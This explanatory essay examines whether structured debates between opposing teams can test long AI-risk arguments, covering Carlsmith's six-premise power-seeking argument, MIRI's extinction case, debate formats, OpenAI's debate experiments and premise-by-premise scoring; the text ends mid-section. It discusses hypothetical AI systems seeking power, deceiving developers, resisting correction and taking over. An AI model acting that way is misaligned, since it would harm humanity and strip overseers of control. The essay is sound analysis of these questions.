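# Can a Debate Between Opposing Teams Test a Long Argument About AI Alignment?

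## What would it mean to test a long argument about AI alignment?

AI alignment is the task of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Some definitions, such as the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), add that the system must keep doing what people want as it becomes more capable. The task is fairly easy for a program that sorts photographs. It is much harder for systems that make long plans, act without supervision and outperform people at most intellectual work, because such a system could pursue a mistaken goal very effectively and resist correction.

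An alignment argument is an argument about how hard alignment is, what happens if it fails, or whether a particular method achieves it. Researchers disagree on all three questions. Several of the best-known arguments run through many steps, from the kinds of AI that companies will build to the fate of humanity, and no experiment can yet settle a whole argument of this kind, though experiments can settle parts of one. Research on badly specified goals, or on systems that meet conditions unlike their training, can establish particular ways that AI can fail, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that such research cannot by itself establish a probability of extinction.

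One proposed way to test such an argument is a public debate. One team defends the argument, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. The judge may be a person, a panel, an audience or a language model. The motion is the exact sentence in dispute, and the burden of proof is the rule that decides which side loses if the judge is undecided. What the debate could reveal depends a good deal on how the argument's claims support one another.

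### Premises, cruxes and chains

A premise is a claim offered in support of a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, so a valid argument can have absurd premises. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so showing that an argument is unsound removes one support for its conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false.

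In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith introduced the alignment problem to newcomers with two claims. Superintelligent AI agents, which would be vastly better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and they might have a motive to do it. Carlsmith then explained that the claim about power depends on two others, that people might build such agents and that the agents would at some point have the option of disempowering humanity. Claims like these, which the conclusion needs but the argument leaves unstated, are called hidden premises.

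A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their view of the conclusion. Two people can reject the same conclusion at different points in the argument, so their cruxes can differ. Carlsmith told the audience that many listeners balk at the idea of machines powerful enough to take over, and asked them to suppose such machines exist and judge the question of motive separately. Someone who finds superintelligence far-fetched may still admit that it would be frightening, and for that person the crux is capability rather than motive.

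Arguments also differ in how their premises support the conclusion. In a chain argument, the conclusion depends on every premise, so the argument fails if any one is false. For example, a prosecutor might have to prove that the accused had the key, knew the hour and owned the gun. A convergent argument has several independent lines of support, as when three strangers each identify the same man, and its conclusion can still hold if one of them fails.

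The wording of the motion often determines how much refuting one argument damages the case for it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer and the way it would lower barriers to dangerous technologies. Nielsen also argues that many people find the story of a "rogue" AI implausible and wrongly dismiss the whole risk along with it. If Nielsen is right, refuting the rogue-AI story would do far more damage to the motion "misaligned AI will seize power from humans" than to the motion "AI could destroy humanity", which would still have another argument to support it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise separates misalignment from harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment, because these need not share causes or safeguards.

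### Carlsmith's six premises

The clearest example of a chain in this field is the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Carlsmith set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave a rough personal probability for each. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

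| Premise | Estimate in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so and yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
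| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%, so in 2021 Carlsmith thought there was about a 95% chance that at least one premise was false. This means Carlsmith considered the argument probably unsound if read as a proof, but still called the remaining risk "disturbingly substantive". Carlsmith would therefore have opposed the motion "all six premises are true", and debating it would not test what the report defends. To test the report, the motion has to state a level of risk, such as "the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5%".

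The table also shows that defenders have the most to gain by arguing for the two premises at 40%. Certainty that alignment is much harder than building something deceptively attractive would raise the total from 5.1% to nearly 13%, and so would certainty that large-scale power-seeking ends in human disempowerment. Certainty about the last premise would raise it only to 5.4%. An attacker can bring the total to zero by refuting any one premise.

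Carlsmith treated the 5% as unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. The 5% was also a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power even if some premise failed. For example, a laboratory might build them out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

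In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total probability to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so it is unclear which of them changed. The product would rise to about 10% if the first two premises were certain and the others stayed the same, or if either of the 40% estimates doubled. In November 2025 Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate has no 2070 deadline or list of premises, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier figures.

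### Do many premises make any conclusion look unlikely?

The best-known objection to this way of reasoning is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Yudkowsky is one of the most prominent people warning that AI will cause human extinction, but his main example is an election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and calculated his overall chance as about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, compared with 74% on prediction markets.

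Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. The most important is a failure to condition. If Trump has already won the early contests, Silver's picture of the race was wrong, and the odds for the later stages should rise accordingly. Even people who know this rule find it hard to revise their beliefs enough for a surprise they are only imagining. People also forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities, which multiply to a very low number over a long list. Ten steps at a cautious-sounding 80% each leave 11%, and twenty leave 1%, so a skeptic who wants a low number can always think of more steps.

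The probability that A and B are both true always equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and the rule extends to any number of premises. The dispute is over whether people can estimate these probabilities correctly. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky cited as an egregious case, replied that his estimates were conditional all along. He had deliberately left out alternative routes because one path looked far likelier than any other, and he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. Even the Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, calls it a "purported" fallacy.

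A reader of that exchange made the best case for Yudkowsky's side. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen and kept properly. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of revival. Nobody can trace such dependencies through some thirty probabilities. It is much easier with six, which is one reason to keep a list of premises short.

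Carlsmith anticipated the objection and granted that all three biases were possible. But Carlsmith replied that a short argument can leave implicit the conditions that a long one states, that a bias in one method of estimation does not make another method better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers while trying to keep them consistent, and admitted to having grown used to thinking in six steps.

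*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the report treats the problem as one of avoiding catastrophe, when one could as well ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, safety is the outcome with a long list of requirements. The review links this to Nate Soares's view that the routes to disaster are more naturally a set of alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how that framing can also mislead, since someone who lists enough alternative routes can make almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

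These objections weaken the final number far more than the list of premises. They imply that judges in a debate must assume the earlier premises are true when they assess a later one, and that attackers deserve no credit merely for splitting one premise into four.

### How far is MIRI's case a chain?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by a different kind of argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mainly by Rob Bensinger, makes five claims. The first is that AI progress does not stop at the human level. The second and third are that superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-directed way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The fourth is that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The fifth is that a sufficiently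 aggressive policy response can still avert catastrophe. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction without such a response at "upward of 90%".

The last claim concerns the remedy, but the other four form a chain. If superintelligence never came, or came without persistent goals or with good ones, the argument for extinction would fail however strong the rest of it was. If all four claims are necessary and their joint probability is above 90%, they must average more than 97% each. The corresponding average for Carlsmith's six premises in 2021 is 61%. MIRI does not calculate this way, and Yudkowsky, who reviewed the essay before publication, advises against it, but the comparison gives an idea of how confident a reader has to be in each claim.

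Within each link, the support is largely convergent, with separate reasons for the same claim. MIRI gives three reasons for the claim about wrong goals: developers grow neural networks by training and cannot directly read or write goals in them; training rewards outward behavior but does not determine the inner goal; and the companies are not taking the problem seriously enough. For the claim about lethality, MIRI lists several motives that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have for removing people, such as to take the resources they use and to eliminate rivals. The superintelligence could also try many methods of takeover at once, and only one would have to work.

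Refuting one takeover scenario does little damage to an argument that offers several routes to the same conclusion. But the scenarios are not fully independent, because each assumes an AI far more capable than everyone trying to stop it. An attacker who refuted that assumption would refute all the scenarios at once. To judge how much independent support an argument's separate lines provide, one has to check which assumptions they share.

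### Five things a test could produce

People who propose to "test" an argument may have different goals, and a debate that serves one goal well may serve another poorly.

The clearest result a test can produce is a broken step, an inference that does not follow. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* claims to have found one. It illustrates the mistake with the argument that a stranger probably has over a million children, because a computer could store the number of children as a 32-bit integer and nearly all such integers exceed a million. The mistake is to replace what one knows about a case with something weaker that it implies, and then to count possibilities. MIRI's remark that most possible goals would be very bad for humans is open to this objection, since nobody will pick a goal at random from all possible ones. But MIRI's reasons for expecting training to go wrong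 do not depend on such a count, so the attacking team would still have to answer them. A test can also miss a false step if neither team can locate it.

A test might instead expose a hidden premise. Readers of *The Problem* objected to its claim that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A defender of the essay conceded that this was hyperbole, since about 40 years separated chess programs of roughly human strength from clearly superhuman ones, and the gap in Go was around eight years. The concession matters because if AI systems of about human ability exist for several years before superintelligence, people can study misalignment in them, put them to work on alignment and use them as guards. A critic whom others in the discussion call Buck concluded that the essay was missing steps and was therefore "(kind of) invalid", even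 if those extra years saved no one. The defender answered that most of the points hold whether AI passes human ability quickly or slowly, and that a short introduction cannot cover every specialist's objection. If that is right, the authors can repair the gap by stating the premise and arguing for it, as is often possible with a hidden premise.

The discussion in *The Problem*'s comment thread also produced something close to a crux. MIRI maintains that people will have to solve many alignment problems "on the first critical try", because a failure in a system able to take over would leave nobody to learn from it. One side compared this to raising a dragon. What people learn from a harmless hatchling has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city, whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. Buck's side agreed that weak systems differ from ones able to take over, but denied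 that the difference makes failure likely, and offered the comparison that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Much then depended on whether the AI systems would be working against their makers while still weak. The discussion had changed few minds by that point, but it had moved from a dispute about extinction to a question on which researchers can collect some evidence.

The crux of a disagreement about AI can be more basic than any claim about AI itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the views of well-known commentators on AI into numbered premises and traces each disagreement to its roots. It finds that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree at root about whether arguments for existential risk contain anything testable and whether those arguments describe a coherent causal path. Neither question is about how any AI system works, so a debate between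 the two about training methods would probably not change either one's mind.

A test could also produce a probability, and forecasters have since put their own numbers on Carlsmith's six premises. A probability is of little use without the event, the date and the conditions. For example, Carlsmith and MIRI give different figures partly because they disagree, and partly because Carlsmith estimated the chance of one kind of catastrophe by 2070, while MIRI estimated the chance of extinction if governments do not act. Two people may also agree on an overall probability of 5% while disagreeing about every premise, so the separate estimates are usually more useful than the overall figure.

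A debate naturally yields a verdict that one side won. This is the most compressed of the five products, and it depends heavily on the burden of proof. Lawfare reviewed the book that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for a general audience and judged its central thesis unproven, because the risk depends on three open questions. That judgment is a defeat for the thesis's defenders if they must prove their case, but it could be a victory if their opponents must disprove it. A verdict also applies to a single text, so defeating Carlsmith's version of the argument does not defeat MIRI's. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that those who warn of catastrophe have no standard argument and no single text to respond to.

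### What one verdict is worth

Suppose that sound arguments win 70% of their debates and unsound ones 40%, and that a reader begins by thinking a certain argument as likely to be sound as not. All these figures are invented. Picture 100 sound and 100 unsound arguments, each going through one debate. Seventy of the sound ones win, and so do forty of the unsound. Among the 110 winners the share of sound arguments is 70/110, so one win moves the reader from 50% to about 64%:

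(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64

Of the ninety arguments that lose, thirty are sound and sixty are unsound, so one loss lowers the reader's confidence that an argument is sound from 50% to about 33%. An argument can therefore lose the debate without being weak. The 33% doesn't apply to the argument's conclusion, which may have other support.

A reader's final estimate depends on their starting estimate as well as the debate's result. A reader who began with Carlsmith's original 5% probability that all six premises are true would move to about 8% after one win by the side defending the argument.

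Repetition helps if the debates are independent. A sound argument has a 34.3% chance of winning three straight debates (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and an unsound one has a 6.4% chance, so three wins raise the reader's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to about 84%. The debates are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the argument was sound, the result of one would not help predict the next. The standard warning is the case of Sally Clark, an English mother arrested for killing her two infant sons, who died in 1996 and 1998. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* uses it to illustrate the error of multiplying probabilities for events that may be connected. Two infants in one family share genes and a home, so if one dies of natural causes, the other is more likely to as well.

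The results of repeated debates share causes too. If the defending team has the better speaker, it will still have the better speaker in the next debate. If the attackers have overlooked a flaw, they will probably overlook it again, and a panel that found superintelligence absurd will still hold that opinion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that a shared factor like these decides all three debates and gives them the same result. Then 52% of sound arguments and 23% of unsound ones win all three. A reader who sees three wins would be about 69% confident that the argument is sound, only five points more than after a single win.

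## How would a debate between two teams run, and which rules keep it honest?

A better speaker or a panel with fixed opinions can tilt every debate in a series toward the same side, but organizers can write rules to limit both problems. Most ideas for these rules come from two established formats. Policy debate is a technical format that American schools and universities run as a competitive sport, and Oxford-style debate is aimed at a general audience.

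In policy debate, an affirmative team of two supports a resolution, or motion, and a negative team of two opposes it. The National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026), which govern an American university championship, give each debater a nine-minute constructive speech to build a case and later a six-minute rebuttal to defend it and answer the other side. After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Each team also gets ten minutes of preparation time to use as it likes, so a debate lasts about an hour and a half. Each judge must then name one winner. If a judge hands in no decision within two hours and 45 minutes of the official start, a coin toss permanently decides that judge's vote.

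The affirmative team speaks first and last. The negative team therefore gives two speeches in a row in the middle, with only a cross-examination between them, and the affirmative team then has six minutes to answer fifteen minutes of speeches.

Oxford-style debate is looser. In the format described in Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*, each side makes opening remarks, the debaters question one another under a moderator, the audience asks questions, and each debater gives a two-minute closing speech. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains more percentage points wins.

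Policy debate suits a long argument about alignment better than the Oxford format does, because it has formal questioning, rules about evidence and judges who keep track of individual points. But it lacks the Oxford format's vote before the debate, which is needed to tell whether the debate changed a judge's mind. A sensible design would combine features of both formats.

### From the motion to the opening speeches

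The organizers begin by setting the motion, which for an argument like Carlsmith's has to name an event, a deadline and a level of probability. If the motion were "misaligned AI threatens humanity", the defending team could retreat to a 1% risk under questioning and return to near-certainty in its closing speech. Policy debaters also have an objection, called topicality, to cases that fall outside the resolution. The negative team can argue that the affirmative team should lose for that reason alone. Attackers could raise the same objection if the defending team argued for a motion about misaligned AI by talking about terrorists who misuse AI.

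Both teams also need the same version of the argument, with numbered premises and a definition for every key term. Ambiguities in the wording are easy to miss. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019 on short, tricky physics problems, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a worse one. Several problems seemed to have one right answer until the researchers began preparing the wrong side and found a reasonable case for it, because the question left something unstated. Organizers can check for such gaps by having someone write a short case for each side before the teams see the motion.

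The organizers then recruit the teams and the judges. At the National Debate Tournament, judges must declare their conflicts of interest and publish an account of how they judge. They should not hear a school they coached or competed for in the past four years, or a debater with whom they have a family or romantic tie. Alignment is a small field and many of its researchers have shared an employer, so a rule this strict would exclude a large share of the people who know the subject best. A judge who works for an AI company also has a financial interest.

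During preparation, the teams exchange sources and outlines of their opening cases. Ten minutes of preparation may be enough for students who have spent a season on one topic, but teams that meet once to debate a text as long as Carlsmith's report probably need weeks.

In the opening speeches, the defending team goes through the premises and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The attacking team names the premises it disputes and accepts the others for the debate. It has good reason to choose only one or two, since refuting one is enough.

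### Questions, rebuttals and the verdict

Cross-examination comes next, and the OpenAI debates illustrate why a debate needs it. At first the debaters took turns writing short statements. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or answer with a new question, and the judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Barnes and colleagues found these debates unreliable even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

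Much of the trouble came from ambiguity. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5, and two lie between 5 and 10. Each claim sounds fine alone, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If the opponent attacks the second claim, the debater replies that "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the opponent says that the two ranges overlap, the debater replies that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5. Asking early enough whether the range includes 5 prevents this. If it does, the two counts cannot simply be added, and if it does not, the second count is wrong.

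The term "power-seeking" in Carlsmith's argument could be treated the same way. It can mean that an AI system gathers money, computing power or access because they help with its task, or that it takes control against people's wishes. Evidence of the first behavior is much easier to find. A defending team could use that evidence to support the third premise and then rely on the second meaning for the fifth, so the attackers should ask for a definition before they choose which premise to attack.

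The teams narrow the dispute in the rebuttals, and the OpenAI rules take this further than policy debate does. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, objects to the other's claims, and either concedes or challenges each objection it receives. One challenged objection then becomes the subject of a new round, and this repeats until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches a set depth. The judge decides the debate on the final round alone, which should concern something small enough to check.

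A round on the third premise might narrow to whether developers can detect a deceptive AI system before they deploy it, and then to one detection method. This is risky because the whole round then depends on that last small claim. Barnes and colleagues had no rule for choosing which objection to pursue, and let the dishonest debater choose to test the format under harsh conditions. In a debate over an alignment argument, where both teams may be sincere, the judges could choose the objection that would change their estimate most.

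Each judge should write down a decision and the reasons for it before talking to the others. Otherwise a confident judge may sway the panel, and five votes would then be little better evidence than one. The National Debate Tournament asks the judges of its final to write critiques for publication. Published reasons would be even more useful in a debate about alignment, because most people who care about the outcome will want to know which premise failed.

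### What do teams add to single debaters?

A team can bring more knowledge to the debate than one person can. Debating Carlsmith's six premises requires knowledge of AI capabilities, company incentives, training methods, security, politics and ethics, and hardly anyone is expert in all of these. If one person has to defend the whole chain, the attackers can win by targeting the premise that person knows least about, even if the argument has no flaw there.

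Assigning specialists to individual premises also creates a risk that nobody will check how the premises fit together. The person defending the fifth premise has to assume that the first four are true, and needs to know exactly what they assert. Each team would benefit from having one member who defends no premise and instead checks that terms keep the same meaning throughout the argument.

A team also has members whom the other side can question separately, as detectives question two suspects in different rooms. Barnes and colleagues took this idea from debates between AIs. A program can be copied, so an opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, before it knew which answer would later be convenient. A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail of its argument at the start, which gives the opponent a fixed argument to attack, or risk contradicting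 itself. In the mathematical model of debate, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a fast algorithm, such questioning expands the range of problems that debate can settle from those solvable with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE) to a class that computer scientists believe is larger (NEXP).

People cannot be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed using a teammate in place of a copy. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each have a partner who leaves the room when the debate begins. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed a definition to suit the current state of the argument, she can challenge him with a question about it. Bob's partner answers the same question after reading only Bob's private notes and the debate up to the point where Bob first used the term. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner.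 If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate. The guess is meant to be hard when Bob answers honestly and easier when he changes his answer to fit later parts of the debate.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this procedure and expected it to need work. Readers soon pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that thinks its chance of winning has fallen below 50% should issue a challenge even if it suspects nothing. One reader suggested that the challenger should ask a yes-or-no question and win if the two partners disagree. This removes the guess, but the challenger can then pick a question so obscure and so remote from the debate that two honest teammates might well answer it differently.

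That weakness is worse for a team of specialists. The scheme works best when teammates know the same things, but specialists are useful because they know things the others do not. The attackers could ask the team's expert on military power how a certain training method works, get a wrong answer and present it as a contradiction. Two people may also disagree about how likely a premise is without either having deceived anyone.

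A milder version seems more practical. Each team would give the judges a page of definitions before the debate, and separate questions could cover only what is on that page. A judge would reject irrelevant questions, and teammates could answer, "Our case does not depend on this." A contradiction would go to the judges as evidence instead of ending the debate. This weakens the deterrent, since a team caught in a contradiction could still win, but it protects honest teams from losing over a trick question.

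### What does each rule prevent, and what does it cost?

The most familiar rule in competitive debate bars new arguments from the closing speeches. Without it, the team that speaks last could save its best point for when nobody can answer it. The *Team Policy Debate Rules* of Stoa, an American league for homeschooled students, tell judges to disregard any new line of argument in a rebuttal but allow new evidence, examples and analysis for an existing one. *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, guidance from a similar league called NCFCA, makes much the same distinction. The judge still has to decide what counts as new, which can be difficult when a team restates an old point in a stronger form.

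The rule makes the debate fairer but less good at finding errors. If an attacker notices a fatal flaw in the last ten minutes, the judges must ignore it, and the argument can win despite the flaw. A public test could keep the late point out of the verdict but publish it afterwards with the other team's reply. Alternatively, both sides could write their statements at the same time, as in the OpenAI debates, so that neither has the last word. But then every reply comes a round late, and the two sides can easily fail to address each other's points.

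A stated burden of proof gives undecided judges a rule for deciding, so that they don't fall back on what they already believed. In Oxford-style debate, the affirmative team generally argues against the status quo, meaning what a mainstream audience would think, according to the Arizona Board of Regents' *Oxford-Style Debate Training for Judges* (2024). That convention works poorly for AI risk, because the public may have no settled view on it. An essay on Debate Central, a University of Vermont debating site, compares the burden of proof to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. It also discusses an earlier proposal to allow ties when no side would win without such a presumption. The essay does not go that far, but the proposal has some appeal for testing an argument. If three of five judges are undecided, that is the most informative fact about the debate, and a win by default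 hides it. The organizers can state and apply a burden of proof and still publish how many judges relied on it.

Evidence rules protect against sources that nobody can check. The National Debate Tournament asks teams to post descriptions of their cases on a shared online list, though an affirmative team may announce a new case. Citations need enough detail for others to find the sources. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) requires debaters to show their evidence to opponents on request. If a team formally accuses its opponents of inventing or distorting evidence, the judge stops the round and examines the evidence. Whichever team is wrong immediately loses the round. This rule discourages fabrication and frivolous accusations, but it may also deter a team that has a well-founded suspicion and no proof.

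Sharing evidence in advance has two drawbacks. Teams arrive with rehearsed answers, so the judges see less of how well each side understands its own case. Also, some of the most relevant evidence about alignment is held privately by AI companies. Under the high-school rules, private correspondence with an author does not count as evidence, and a similar rule here would exclude an engineer's account of an unpublished experiment. Excluding it would probably still be right, because the other team could not check it, but the verdict would then apply only to the public evidence.

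Flooding means making more claims than the other side has time to answer. It works because judges accept unanswered arguments, as the *General Debate Judge Guide* tells them to do even if they personally disagree. Many policy debaters therefore speak at around 300 words a minute. At that speed, the negative team's two consecutive speeches contain about 4,500 words, and the affirmative team has time for about 1,800 in reply. A listener who is new to the subject has little chance of following either team.

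The remedy is a cap on the number of claims. Barnes and colleagues limited each debater to between two and four claims in support of a position, and to 250 characters for the whole argument, about two short sentences. The length limit made ambiguity worse, because debaters had no room to say precisely what they meant. Limiting the number of claims, but leaving plenty of room to explain each one, avoids most of that problem. It still handicaps some arguments more than others. Carlsmith's chain fits a limit of six claims exactly, but MIRI's case for wrong goals rests on several separate reasons for the same conclusion, and a cap might force its defenders to leave some of them out.

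Debaters also tend to defend every point, even those they privately think they have lost, because conceding looks weak. Giving credit for concessions is meant to change that. Under the OpenAI rules, a debater who concedes an objection adds it to their own argument and continues. In *Anti-Debate*, presented by the science communicator Liv Boeree, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball first debated AI regulation in the usual way, then each made the best case for the other's views and attacked his own.

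The reward for conceding a point is hard to set, because teams will concede trivial matters if concessions earn points and will concede nothing if they don't. Barnes and colleagues admitted that they did not know how a judge should interpret a concession. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from making any objection with a better chance than that, however weak, so a failure to challenge a claim may reflect tactics more than the claim's truth. When the motion concerns a probability, a team can at least concede naturally by lowering its estimate for a premise, say from 40% to 30%, and defending the lower figure, whereas conceding that a premise is false would end a chain argument.

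Judges whom both sides accept make it harder for the loser to dismiss the result. For its later elimination rounds, the National Debate Tournament lists nine judges and asks each team's coach to approve at least seven. Any two selections of seven from the nine share at least five names, which is enough for a panel of five. Both sides also agreed on the judges for the debate on the origin of COVID-19, which had $100,000 at stake. But each side rejects the people most likely to vote against it. In a debate about AI risk, this could remove nearly everyone who has thought hard enough about the subject to have an opinion, and leave a panel that is fair but easy to mislead.

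The last rule is that the teams switch sides. If people choose their own, the more famous or more practiced advocates may end up on one side, and the verdict will partly reflect that. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate 101* explains that teams in school tournaments switch sides from round to round. To test an alignment argument, the same two teams could debate it twice, swapping sides in between, before two different panels. Two wins for the defending side would be some evidence for the argument, while two wins for the same team would more likely mean that it debates better.

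Swapping sides doubles the work, and by the second debate each team has already heard the other's best material. Assigning sides also loses the experience of believers. Someone who has defended a position for ten years knows which objections have failed before and which replies persuaded people, while a newcomer with two weeks to prepare may present a weaker version without realizing it. One compromise is to let believers advise both teams during preparation but keep them out of the debate itself, much as the National Debate Tournament forbids coaching once a round has begun.

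### A debate with assigned sides and no judge

A debate on the online forum LessWrong shows how some of these choices work in practice. In Ben and Lawrence's *Debate*, two participants argued over whether it is ethical to work at AI capabilities companies, which build ever more powerful AI. A random draw assigned Ben to argue that it is and Lawrence to argue that it is not, and both warned readers that these were not necessarily their real views. They wrote each round of statements simultaneously, and after the opening statements they questioned each other aloud for about 20 minutes. The debate took about an hour and 45 minutes in total. Each side had only one debater, and nobody judged the result.

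Drawing sides at random seems to have helped preparation. Both participants spent 15 minutes walking and thinking about the subject before they knew their sides, and one described this as an intense search for the case against their own usual view. But the draw did not make up for a vague motion. Ben argued that working at such a company is "sometimes" ethical and listed four kinds of exception, such as having a concrete plan to prevent disaster. Lawrence argued that people in practice almost never meet such conditions. Both claims can be true, and in the rebuttals Ben and Lawrence worked out that they largely agreed. In his summary, Lawrence estimated that perhaps fewer than ten people fit any of the four exceptions, out of thousands who had joined a laboratory citing safety.

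They still disagreed on a narrower question, whether some employees would accept a personal board of three people, any two of whom could make them resign. Ben thought some would. Lawrence doubted it, but pointed out that they could find out by trying. A judge forced to name a winner would have had to choose between two compatible positions, and might have missed this narrower question. A reader objected, however, that both debaters had assumed capabilities research is harmful, and assigning sides does not guard against a shared assumption. For many people who work at these companies, the crux is whether anyone can make AI safe without also making it more capable, which the debate never addressed.

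The debate itself did not settle the event in question, the deadline, the burden of proof or the judges, but two people betting in the comments on the same page agreed on all four in a few short messages. A reader predicted that AI agents would soon be able to begin improving themselves, and another participant offered $500 at even odds against it. They set a deadline of August 23, 2026, and named three people who could rule if they disagreed. They also agreed that a close call would count against the prediction, and that the result could be reversed if secret work came to light within another 12 months.

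### Scoring each premise before and after

Each judge can give a probability for every premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, once before the debate and once after. Voting for one side instead would discard most of what the judge has learned.

Suppose a judge starts with Carlsmith's 2021 figures, and the debate changes only the estimate for the third premise, which says that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones. It rises from 40% to 60%, which takes the product from 5.1% to 7.7%:

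0.65 × 0.80 × **0.60** × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.7%

The judge's estimate of the risk has grown by half. The judge would still vote both times for a motion that the risk is at least 5%, and both times against a motion that it is at least 10%. Under the 10% motion, the defending team loses even though the only change was in its favor. A single vote doesn't show how much the estimate changed, in which direction, or because of which premise.

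A vote among several judges can hide even more. The next table shows three imaginary judges who all start with Carlsmith's figures. Their figures for the premises not shown in the table do not change.

| Judge | Third premise | Fifth premise | Total after the debate | Vote on "at least 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% → 60% | 40% | 7.7% | For |
| Second | 40% | 40% → 20% | 2.6% | Against |
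| Third | 40% → 60% | 40% → 27% | 5.2% | For |

The defending team wins a normal ballot by two votes to one. Under the Oxford rule, the attackers win because all three judges would have supported the motion at the start and one has changed sides. The scores for each premise explain both results. The defenders did well on the difficulty of alignment, and the attackers did well on whether power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity. The third judge changed their mind substantially about two premises, but their total barely moved.

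The same problem affects larger audiences. O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* gives an example in which support for a motion rises from 40% to 45% and opposition rises from 35% to 43%. The opposition wins because it gained more, though it still has fewer supporters. The totals also don't show who changed their minds. The 13% may all have been undecided people who picked a side, or many more people may have switched in both directions, with most of the switches canceling out.

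Scoring by premise has difficulties too. Judges will anchor on Carlsmith's figures if they see them first, so they should write down their own before reading his. People are also bad at assuming that earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one, as Yudkowsky warned. As a simple check, each judge should also give an overall probability. If the premises multiply to 8% and the judge's overall estimate is 25%, the judge either is thinking of a route to catastrophe that the list omits or has made a mistake in conditioning, and should be asked which. Multiplication is the wrong method for a convergent argument, so judges should instead estimate how strong the case would be without each line of support.

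### A control with planted errors

The organizers need to run the format on arguments whose flaws they already know, because even a careful record of how judges changed their minds does not show whether they changed them for the better.

For the control, someone who takes no other part in the debates could collect 40 long arguments that specialists have checked, from fields where the right answer is known. This person would plant one error in each of 20 arguments, such as a word that changes its meaning between two premises or a step that does not follow, and leave the other 20 unchanged. Teams would then debate all 40 under identical rules, and neither the teams nor the judges would know which arguments contain an error.

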